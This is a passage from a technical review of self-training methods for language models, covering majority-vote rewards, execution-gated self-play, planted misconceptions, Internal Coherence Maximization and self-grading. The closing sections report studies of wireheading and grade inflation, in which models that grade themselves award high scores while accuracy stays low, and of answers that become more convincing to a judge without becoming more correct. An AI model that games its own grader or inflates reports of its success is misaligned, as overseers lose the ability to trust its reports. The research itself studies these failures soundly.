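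The agreement reward failed in both languages without the gate, so unpredictable outputs can't be the whole cause. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its accuracy. In Python, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the solver agreed with itself almost perfectly and was almost always wrong. The gap also grew in the twin but stayed smaller. Pu and colleagues call this collapse irreversible, but they report no run in which they turned the gate back on.

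They also found that a truth-checked proposer made an ungated solver fail sooner when the solver was rewarded for agreement. They attribute this to the proposer's clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's responses come to agree more quickly. The evidence is one pair of Python runs that ended at nearly the same accuracy. In the twin, the solver with the truth-checked proposer finished with higher accuracy (0.38 compared with 0.18), so the effect may not be general.

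### Letting some bad tasks through

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate must be by letting through a fixed share of the programs that failed its test (the leak rate). They used the unchecked proposer and the agreement reward. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on output prediction fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but it fell to 0.004 at 40%.

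The average score over several kinds of task did not reveal the failure. At the 40% leak rate, the model could no longer do the task it was training on, but the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The average fell below its starting value only at a leak rate of 70%.

The share of bad tasks in the pool can be much higher than the leak rate. If nine in ten proposals failed the test, a 5% leak would make about 31% of the newly admitted tasks bad. Pu and colleagues point out that leaked tasks change what the proposer writes next, which can make the contamination grow. They use this to explain a collapse at a 40% leak rate, where $J$, computed for the gate as 1 minus the leak rate, is still 0.6. The comparison with $J$ is loose, because the theory behind it concerns random errors in a reward, not which tasks reach a solver that rewards agreement.

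In another run, the gate was strict for the first 150 steps and had a 5% leak after that. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in the strict run. This is puzzling because the same leak from the start had done almost no harm. Leaks that start late may do more harm, or runs with identical settings may differ this much. The paper reports no repeated runs that would distinguish these explanations.

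### How a gate brings in outside information

The agreement reward never uses a program's real output, but the Python interpreter still influences training by determining which tasks the solver sees. It checks whether each program has a definite output, which is information the model didn't produce. When a program has one, the responses of a model that can already follow code will often agree on the right answer, so rewarding agreement strengthens a useful skill. Responses can also agree when a program has no definite output, but that agreement isn't evidence of correctness.

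Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability, but the self-play runs lasted at most 700 steps. The competition problems in the long majority-vote runs also had definite answers, and those runs still collapsed, some only after about 1,000 steps. Late in the strict run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, so the solver was mostly repeating old ones. This repetition may have helped stability, since small, repeated sets of questions were also stable under majority voting.

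This gate also cannot catch a model's misconception about a program that works properly. For example, Python rounds 54.5 to 54 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but Qwen3-4B-Base usually answers 55. A program that prints the rounded value gives the same output every time, so the gate would admit it, and the agreement reward would then favour the wrong answer.

### A planted misreading of "at most"

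In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) tested which misconceptions self-play can correct. They fine-tuned the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to read "at most $n$" as "less than $n$". In each round of self-play, the model received about 3,000 requests to write a one-sentence task and a program that carries it out. It attempted each usable task eight times, seeing only the description and the input, and was trained to imitate the attempts that matched the answer key.

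Suppose a task asks how many of the prices 3, 5, 7 and 9 are at most 7. The correct answer is three, and the misreading gives two. For this task to correct the model directly, three conditions must hold:

- *The task exposes the error.* If the list contained no 7, both readings would give the same answer.
- *The key contradicts the error.* If the model's own program counts the prices below 7, Python will correctly run it and return two, which becomes the key.
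- *The task passes the filter.* The loop keeps a task only if between one and seven of the eight attempts match the key.

The model's own programs failed the second condition. In the first round after strong planting, the key matched the misreading on all 431 tasks about "at most" that Chauhan and colleagues could check. They also tried keys from programs that the original model, without the planted misreading, wrote for the same descriptions. These programs gave the correct count on 88% to 94% of the checked tasks and crashed on the rest, which never reached training.

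The table shows how often the model answered correctly after three rounds, on test lists that contained the limit. The control runs had no tasks about "at most".

| Planting and seed | After planting | Key from own code | Control | Key from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, seed 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Strong, seed 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Weak, seed 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
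| Weak, seed 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

As they acknowledge, the set-up almost guarantees that the model's own code will fail, since running a program can't show that it answers the wrong question. The success in the last column is also a best case, because they chose a key-writer they knew didn't share the error.

Execution worked much better on misconceptions about Python itself, where the question was what a given program prints and running the program gives the answer. Before training, the model gave the wrong answer in 61% of its attempts at rounding problems that exposed its mistake. After three rounds of training with answer keys from execution, this rate fell to 4% in both seeds.

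When the key was instead the model's own unchecked claim about the output, the rate rose to 67% in one seed and fell to 42% in the other. The model's mistakes were too inconsistent for training to reinforce the error reliably. In the first round of the seed where the rate rose, 22 of the 60 claimed outputs on such tasks were correct, 14 matched the misconception, and 24 were wrong in some other way.

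### The filter that discards corrections

Even a correct answer key helps little if the model almost never produces the correct answer. GRPO with gold rewards has the same limitation. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, fewer than 1% of tasks will have a correct answer among eight attempts, and the filter discards the other tasks.

Chauhan and colleagues planted a second error by training the model to count from zero, so that it gave the third-smallest number when asked for the second-smallest. It then did this in at least 99% of attempts. In the first round of one run, the original model supplied a correct key for 395 of 428 such tasks, but only one task passed the filter. After six rounds, the error rate had fallen only from 100% to 96%.

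The filter admits more corrective tasks as an error weakens. In the most successful "at most" run, it admitted 9 in the first round, then 38, 76 and 114. The first-round count did not predict the outcome, as the other runs started with 17 to 31 such tasks but improved less.

In one later run, the counting error fell to 61%. When it began to fall, only eight tasks about it had entered training, two with the wrong answer key. Chauhan and colleagues don't know why it fell, though training on other tasks can also shift a belief.

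### New errors in place of old ones

The model that learned to include the limit also began to count some prices above it. For example, if the prices are 4, 5, 6, 9, 9, 13 and 17 and the question asks how many are at most 16, the correct reading and the planted misreading both give six. The corrected model sometimes counted the 17 as well.

On lists without the limit, such overcounts rose from 1–7% of answers to 18–38% after three rounds in all four runs that used the original model's keys. In the run that Chauhan and colleagues extended to six rounds, the model was right 88% of the time on lists containing the limit, so a test aimed only at the original error would have shown nearly complete success. But on lists without the limit, the number of questions for which its most likely answer was right fell from 37 of 50 to 23.

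Of the 10,924 training tasks about "at most", only four had a list without the limit. The corrections on all the others fitted both the right rule and a rule that counts up to the nearest value at or above the limit. The filter may also have contributed to the error, because it selected attempts only by their final answer. In 95 of the 840 solutions that Chauhan and colleagues could analyse, the model listed a value above the limit and still reached the correct total. They can't say whether the tasks or the filter mattered more. The planting itself is another possible cause, since every planted example had the limit in the list.

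They asked the model to write the missing cases, but none of the 2,061 tasks they could check had a list without the limit. The model often changed the task description instead, for example by adding that the limit itself doesn't count. That addition makes the misreading's answer correct, so the task no longer tests the error, and even an independent key that follows the description will agree with that answer. The original model wrote lists without the limit in 27% of its tasks, so the planting explains why they were missing, but the original model also changed descriptions in this way.

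New errors also appeared as the Python misconceptions were corrected, though less consistently. After training, the model more often gave the remainder of −90 divided by 9 as 9 instead of 0. In one seed, the control run developed some of the same error, so the corrective tasks can't be the only cause.

### What it means to call a loop grounded

Developers often call self-play *grounded* when a program outside the model runs code or checks proofs, but such a program can catch one kind of error and miss another. Running code corrected the model's beliefs about rounding but not its misreading of "at most", because running a program shows what it prints, not whether it does what the task required. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

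For a known error, developers can count how many tasks expose it, how many of those have a key that contradicts it, and how many of those then pass the filter. If any of these numbers is zero, the loop has no direct way to correct the error. Unknown errors are harder to check, because developers can't tell in advance whether another source of keys shares them. Even the original model made the counting-from-zero mistake in 5% to 34% of the keys it wrote for those tasks.

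These experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on tasks chosen because the answers are easy to check. *Survive or Collapse* reports no repeated seeds, and the false-belief study used two, which gave correct-answer rates as far apart as 0.28 and 0.58 under the same settings. The wider field is similarly narrow, since 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. As with the long runs, the exact figures may not carry over to much larger systems. The failure of answer keys produced by the model's own code is less likely to depend on scale, because a program that contains the misreading returns the same wrong count whatever the size of the model that wrote it.

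## Measurements of why wrong votes often do little harm

Each step of majority-vote training combines many questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* finds that a wrong vote has little effect on its own question and that errors on different questions mostly cancel, so the combined update points in nearly the same direction as one based on correct answers. Proofs about a single question suggest that this training can only strengthen the answer a model already gives most often. This finding is the strongest evidence that self-training can do more, but it holds only while the errors have little in common.

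### How little a vote affects its own question

Each question in a batch contributes a gradient, and the training step adds these up:

$$G(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i(r)$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions, and $g_i(r)$ is question $i$'s contribution to the update, calculated from the advantages of its responses under the reward $r$. If the majority answer to a question is correct, the majority-vote and gold rewards are identical, so the question makes the same contribution to both updates. The two updates therefore differ only because of questions whose majority answer is wrong.

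The researchers took a tiny step along one question's gradient and measured how much the model's output on that question changed. A step of the same size along another question's gradient changed the output on the first question more than half as much. In a full batch, most of the change in a question's output therefore comes from the other questions. With 64 or 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output on two Qwen3 models, and for 0.83% on a Llama model. With eight questions, the share was between 3% and 30%.

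These percentages slightly overstate how small the shifts are, because the measure of change grows with the square of the step. A share of 0.09% means a shift about 3% as large as the whole batch's, and 0.83% means one about 9% as large, which are both still small.

In the first batch of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was correct only about a third of the time. On 76 questions, the majority answer was wrong but some responses were correct. The researchers estimate that the majority-vote update still raised the average gold reward on 82% of these 76 questions. Almost all of this improvement came from training on the other questions in the batch, which helped about as much as it would have with gold rewards.

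### Shrinkage and misdirection

The study splits the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp,\qquad R_\perp=\frac{\|E_\perp\|}{\|G_{\text{gold}}\|}$$

*Shrinkage*, $\beta$, is the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the majority-vote update. It acts much like a lower learning rate. *Misdirection*, $R_\perp$, is the size of the majority-vote update's component perpendicular to the gold update, divided by the size of the gold update. Only this component changes the direction of training.

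As a small example, suppose that four questions each have a gold gradient of (1, 0), and that wrong votes add errors to some of them:

| Errors | Combined update | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0) | Same as gold |
| (−1, 0) | (3, 0) | Shrinkage of 25%, same direction |
| (0, 2) and (0, −2) | (4, 0) | The errors cancel |
| (0, 2) and (0, 2) | (4, 4) | The update is 45° off |

Real errors rarely cancel this neatly. But the total of many unrelated errors grows only with the square root of their number, while the total of contributions that share a direction grows in proportion to their number. Suppose a fifth of the questions have errors of length 2, each pointing up or down at random. The update is then typically about 5° off with 100 questions and 0.5° off with 10,000. If all the errors point up, the update is 22° off in both cases.

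The general formula is

$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of questions with a wrong majority, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of the sideways errors and the gold gradients. The *coherence* of the errors, $\rho_e$, measures how closely they align with each other on average, and $\rho_g$ does the same for the gold gradients. A value of 0 means no shared direction, and 1 means that they all point the same way.

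If $\rho_e$ is zero, misdirection shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, no matter how many votes are wrong. If $\rho_e$ is positive, misdirection never falls below about $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, whatever the batch size.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between two questions' gold gradients was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. (The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) For the majority-vote errors, it was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. Even at an average cosine of 0.022, the shared part of the gold signal adds up over many questions. On the three models tested, it outweighed the part specific to each question once the batch had more than 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model.

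### Agreement with gold on five models

Even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and compared updates across them. They calculated the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half and the gold update on the other ($X$), between the two gold updates ($Y$), and between the two majority-vote updates ($Z$). The corrected agreement,

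$$c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

estimates what the cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates would be with unlimited questions. As a ratio of estimates, it can come out slightly above 1.

| Model | Gold and gold ($Y$) | Majority vote and gold ($X$) | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
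| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The estimates are close to 1 on every model, but some are imprecise. For the Llama models, the 95% intervals extend down to 0.92 and 0.94, so the angle between the updates could be roughly 20°.

The comparison also omits questions whose responses all received the same gold reward, because they have no gold gradient. This removes 92 of the 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. The reported counts suggest that the model answered nearly all of these wrong every time, so the vote is least likely to be right on them. Including them barely changed the corrected agreement (0.985), but misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75, and the angle between the two updates widened from about 22° to 28°.

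### The same error rate with different results

To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure, the researchers flipped the same share of gold rewards in two ways on the same set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they chose the rewards to flip at random. In the other, they rejected the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones.

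| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected agreement, random flips | Corrected agreement, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips made the update smaller but left its direction intact, even when 30% of the rewards were flipped. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rewards flips, the average update is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the gold update, or 40% of it at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. This factor equals $J$ from the experiments with planted errors when both error rates are $\varepsilon$. Under the shared rule, every question pushed the model toward short responses, and at 30% the update pointed slightly away from the gold update.

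Confidence rewards also favour the same kind of response on every question. Intuitor's self-certainty reward had a corrected agreement of 0.90 on this model but only 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. Adjusting for response length raised the Qwen2.5-7B figure to 0.96, so most of the error there came from a length preference shared across questions. On the two Llama models, agreement was only 0.76 and 0.79 after the same adjustment.

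### Twenty steps of training

The repaired majorities mentioned earlier came from a run in which Qwen3-4B-Base trained on majority votes. The test problems were the hardest in MATH-500, and almost none appeared in the training data. After 20 steps, 13 of the 66 wrong majorities had become correct, and 3 of the 68 correct ones had become wrong.

Some of these changes would have happened by chance, because each majority came from 64 samples. When the researchers compared two sets of 32 samples from the same trained model, about 7% of the questions with a wrong majority answer in one set had a correct one in the other. At that rate, about five of the 66 would have become correct by chance. The remaining eight or so are good evidence that training on some questions can correct the answers to others, though the number is small.

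Training with gold rewards still produced higher accuracy. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-response vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with gold rewards. With majority-vote rewards, single-response accuracy rose much more than vote accuracy, so most of the gain was sharpening.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap at step 10, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. One possible cause of the gap is that small errors accumulate from step to step. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold gradients. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had been unrelated, but nine steps are too few to show what happens over hundreds.

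The researchers also tested labels from the untrained model. At step 20, 33% of these labels were correct, compared with 35% of the current model's votes. Yet they delivered only 63% of the gold update, while the current votes delivered 98%. This is consistent with Shafayat and colleagues' finding that fixed labels kept training stable, because labels can give a weaker signal at each step and still help prevent collapse.

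### Internal Coherence Maximization

A different method has one answer correct another before any training takes place. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic and its collaborators, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It labels a set of claims, such as "this solution is correct", as true or false so that the labels fit together. For a labelled set $D$, the score is

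$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

The first term is high when the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the claim $x_i$ and all the other labelled claims. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, the search could raise its score by giving every claim the same label.

The search works as follows:

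1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model considers most likely given the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked true, by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ decreases during the search.

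Accepting some changes for the worse helps the search leave a poor set of labels. The search can also reverse early mistakes when later labels contradict them. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, starting from entirely wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels, using the 8-billion-parameter version for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other two tasks.

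| Task | Untrained model | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |

The untrained scores understate what the models knew, which is why these gains look too large for a method that only amplifies first guesses. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between the untrained score and the score with many correctly labelled examples. Much of the initial difficulty was therefore in recognising the task rather than judging the claims.

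Another problem with the TruthfulQA result, which Shrivastava and colleagues point out, is that its consistency rule used the correct answers to determine which claims must share a label. If the model could recognise one false claim in a group, the rule could then supply the right label for the others.

Wen and colleagues also found that ICM's labels worked better than gold labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. They suggest that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task. If so, mistakes that fit this understanding may do little damage in training because the model would make them anyway, but training on them won't correct them.

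### Training an assistant with ICM

In an earlier version of their paper, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 6,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of such models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. They used each reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the assistant trained with the ICM reward model won 60% of head-to-head comparisons.

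With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen and colleagues found that the two versions scored about the same on average, though the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model judged the assistants in both experiments, so the results don't directly show which assistant people would prefer. Still, labels from a model's own judgement can support a full round of reinforcement learning, at least when the reward model stays fixed during that round.

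Attempts to reproduce and extend the method had mixed results. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Nobody could have known when to stop the search without the correct answers.

They also tested simpler self-labelling methods on about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000. Runs trained on gold labels improved by around ten percentage points, while most of the self-labelling runs stayed level or collapsed to between 50% and 55%. They did not test ICM itself at that size. Using one fixed set of labels prevented the collapse but did not match gold-label training.

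### Errors that many questions share

ICM finds labels that fit one concept, but nothing in its score requires that concept to be the intended one. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The outcome can be worse when another concept is more prominent than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on methods related to ICM, though not on ICM itself. Some of these methods fed the model's labels back into its prompt, and others used simple classifiers that read its internal activations. The researchers took pairs of mathematics solutions and, to a randomly chosen solution in each pair, added a note saying that a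 character agreed with it. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points.

Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct. The labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Every label then contains the same kind of error, which adding more statements doesn't average out.

Common misconceptions should have a similar effect on majority voting. A model that reads "at most" as "less than" will make the same mistake on every question where the difference matters, and each wrong vote will push the shared parameters in the same direction. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts that self-generated labels will fail in such cases but doesn't test this prediction. Its measurements mainly cover competition mathematics, where one wrong answer may have little to do with the next.

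Developers who lack correct answers can't simply measure whether their model's errors are shared. The study calculates each error as the difference between the majority-vote and gold gradients, which requires the gold rewards. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures could go unnoticed for the same reason.

### Repeated questions and long runs

The one-question equations and the batch measurements describe opposite extremes. When a model trains on only one question, that question's vote determines the whole update. The gradient study used 256 different questions per step and never got through its set of 29,000, so no question had to come up twice. Training that revisits questions falls between these extremes. A question's wrong vote may contribute little to each update, but it pushes the model in much the same direction every time, so the effects add up.

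*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports an extreme case in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 for up to 240 passes. Its answers came to agree almost completely, but nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and its accuracy fell from an already low 0.8% to zero. With the same questions and number of passes, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 6.1% to 17.4%. Repetition is therefore not enough to cause failure, and models that start with more correct answers seem better able to withstand it.

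*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracked individual problems while three models trained repeatedly on small test sets. Overall, it classed 21.6% of the problems as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. The damage depended heavily on the model, with 53.8% of MATH-500 problems degrading for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

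The two studies count different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the 13 repaired majorities. The tracking study counts a problem as learned only if the model goes from failing to solving it, but it can count a partial loss of accuracy as degradation. The Llama model's average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. It could not have exceeded 46.2% if the model had lost every degraded problem completely, so some of the losses must have been partial. The study is still good evidence that average scores can hide many losses on repeated questions.

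The late decline on large sets of questions needs another explanation, because it can begin before any question repeats. The gradient measurements may stop too early to capture it. They cover 20 steps of 256 questions, or 5,120 in total, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. This comparison is rough because the models differ.

Errors could also become more alike as training continues. At first, wrong answers differ from question to question and their effects mostly cancel. Once a model begins to favour the same final answer everywhere, wrong votes on many questions reward the same change, and larger batches no longer help cancel them out. This would explain why accuracy can improve for hundreds of steps and then drop abruptly, but confirming it would require measuring the gradients just before and during a collapse.

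## Models that grade their own work, in experiments and in use

A developer can ask a model to judge responses to tasks that majority voting can't score, such as writing a summary, a story or a piece of advice. If the judge tends to give long answers higher scores, it does so on every question, so larger batches do not cancel its errors.

### From written principles to self-graded answers

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early system of this kind. A model decides which of two answers better follows a set of written principles (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*). These decisions train a separate preference model, which supplies the reward. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF, 2023) follows similar steps, and its developers found that it worked about as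 well as human feedback for summarisation.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) dropped the separate reward model because a frozen one cannot improve during training. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model graded its own answers over three rounds. It then outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model compares responses. Yuan and colleagues report that it also became a better judge. However, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods did poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead.

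The theory of self-rewarding doesn't yet fit this practice well. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but its training procedure uses the log-probability of a response as the reward. This rewards the model's confidence in a response, which can differ from the grade it would write.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both writer and judge. The model writes four responses to a prompt and compares each pair four times. Responses that win more often get a higher reward. A judgement gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. This second reward makes the judge more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If the judge always picks the more flowery of two stories, all its judgements get the full reward because they agree with each other.

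Within a few dozen steps, Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the reward for the judge, it reached only 54.5%, so consistency seems to have helped. Ou and colleagues also tested removing two safeguards against known biases. Without the control on length, summaries soon grew past 1,000 tokens, compared with about 600 with it. Without swapping the order of the two responses, the judge came to favour whichever appeared second. Other models did all the scoring, so any bias they shared with Qwen3-8B would have looked like an improvement.

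### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied wireheading, the most direct way for self-grading to fail. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task the reward is meant to measure. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food.

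Their formal result concerns an agent whose reward, between 0 and 1, depends on what it observes and not on the true state of the world. Suppose that one action, $a_w$, is always available and always produces an observed reward of 1. Every honest action $a$ produces an average reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest total reward that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with a discount factor of $\gamma$. Then

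$$Q^*(s,a_w)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\qquad Q^*(s,a)\le Q^*(s,a_w)-(1-r_{\text{task}})$$

An agent that always manipulates its reward receives 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that works honestly on the first step earns $r_{\text{task}}$ for that step and at most 1 for each later step, so its total is lower by at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $r_{\text{task}}=0.8$, the manipulating agent gets 10 and the honest one gets at most 9.8.

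A model that sets its own reward by writing a grade meets these conditions, because it can always write the top grade. The proof shows which policy earns the most, but not whether training will find it. Africa and Ting therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on single-digit arithmetic, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and on summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds and used 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

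| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the grade's effect on training or from chance.

On summarisation, the Llama model in the Selfgrade condition soon earned a reward of about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting define *grade inflation* as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when training ignored the grade. It was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. A model can also learn a task while inflating its grades, as Mistral-7B did on arithmetic, where its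 accuracy was 75%.

Training adjusted the answer and the grade together, so a high grade also reinforced the answer before it, whether good or bad. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, the reward hardly varies and provides little signal for improving the answers.

In the summarisation figures, "accuracy" is a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so inflation of 0.55 doesn't mean the model was overconfident by that amount. Ou and colleagues' results also cast doubt on ROUGE as a measure of quality. With GPT-4o as the judge, their model had a 99% win rate against a model trained directly on a version of ROUGE. The comparison between Africa and Ting's conditions is more reliable, since both use the same measure.

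### Wrong answers that convince the judge

Many self-grading systems ask for the grade in a separate request, so the model can't simply add a top mark to its answer. But training can still change the answers in ways that earn better grades. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and used the solutions only to measure the outcome.

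After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers, the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, which is good evidence that self-judgement caused the inflation. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the wrong answers after one round of training (89%, up from 65%), so the answers themselves had become more convincing. Judges from other model families also accepted them more often. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before, so padding does not explain the increase.

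If $a$ is the model's accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap is

$$\text{acceptance}-\text{accuracy}=(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}-a\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

The gap between the judge's score and the model's accuracy $a$ can never exceed $1-a$, so a model that is usually right has little room for inflation. Zhou left more room by deliberately keeping accuracy low, preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap was 9 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy started at 89% and the judge slightly underestimated it.

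The 74-point gap therefore depends on an artificial handicap. But a smaller model that was allowed to reason, and solved about 30% of a set of programming problems, had a gap of 28 points before any training. Models are also likely to have low accuracy on the questions where developers most want a substitute for correct answers.

The judge was capable of catching these mistakes. It accepted 72% of the wrong answers when the prompt merely told it to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing.

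Inflation is not inevitable, since it appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B for all 100 steps of training, measured against an answer key withheld from the judge. An alternative judge in the same study also gave too little reward, so calibration may not be what prevented inflation. The run was also short, so inflation might have appeared later. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which rewards a model according to an evaluator's answers about its work, reports that accuracy dropped late in training while the reward kept rising.

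### Gains from a frozen judge

Pang and colleagues had more success with a method they call Reinforcement Learning Contemplation. They ask a model whether an answer is correct, or to score it from 1 to 10, and use the reply as the reward. A frozen copy of the starting model grades every answer, so training cannot change the grading standards. A KL penalty may also make it harder for the trained model to find answers that exploit the grader.

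They trained FLAN-T5-Large, a small model with 780 million parameters, for 6,000 steps on each of 12 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. Average accuracy rose from 31.2% to 37.1% with self-grading. Training on correct answers instead raised it to 43.9%, so self-grading achieved a little under half of that gain. These figures come from the last three iterations of training, so they do not depend on stopping at a favourable moment.

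The benefit of self-grading varied between tasks. On questions about a table of penguins, accuracy rose from 15.7% to 29.8%. On Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no puzzles about who is telling the truth, self-grading reached 53%, barely better than guessing, while training on correct answers reached 72%. On another yes-or-no task, about following directions, self-grading did slightly better than training on correct answers.

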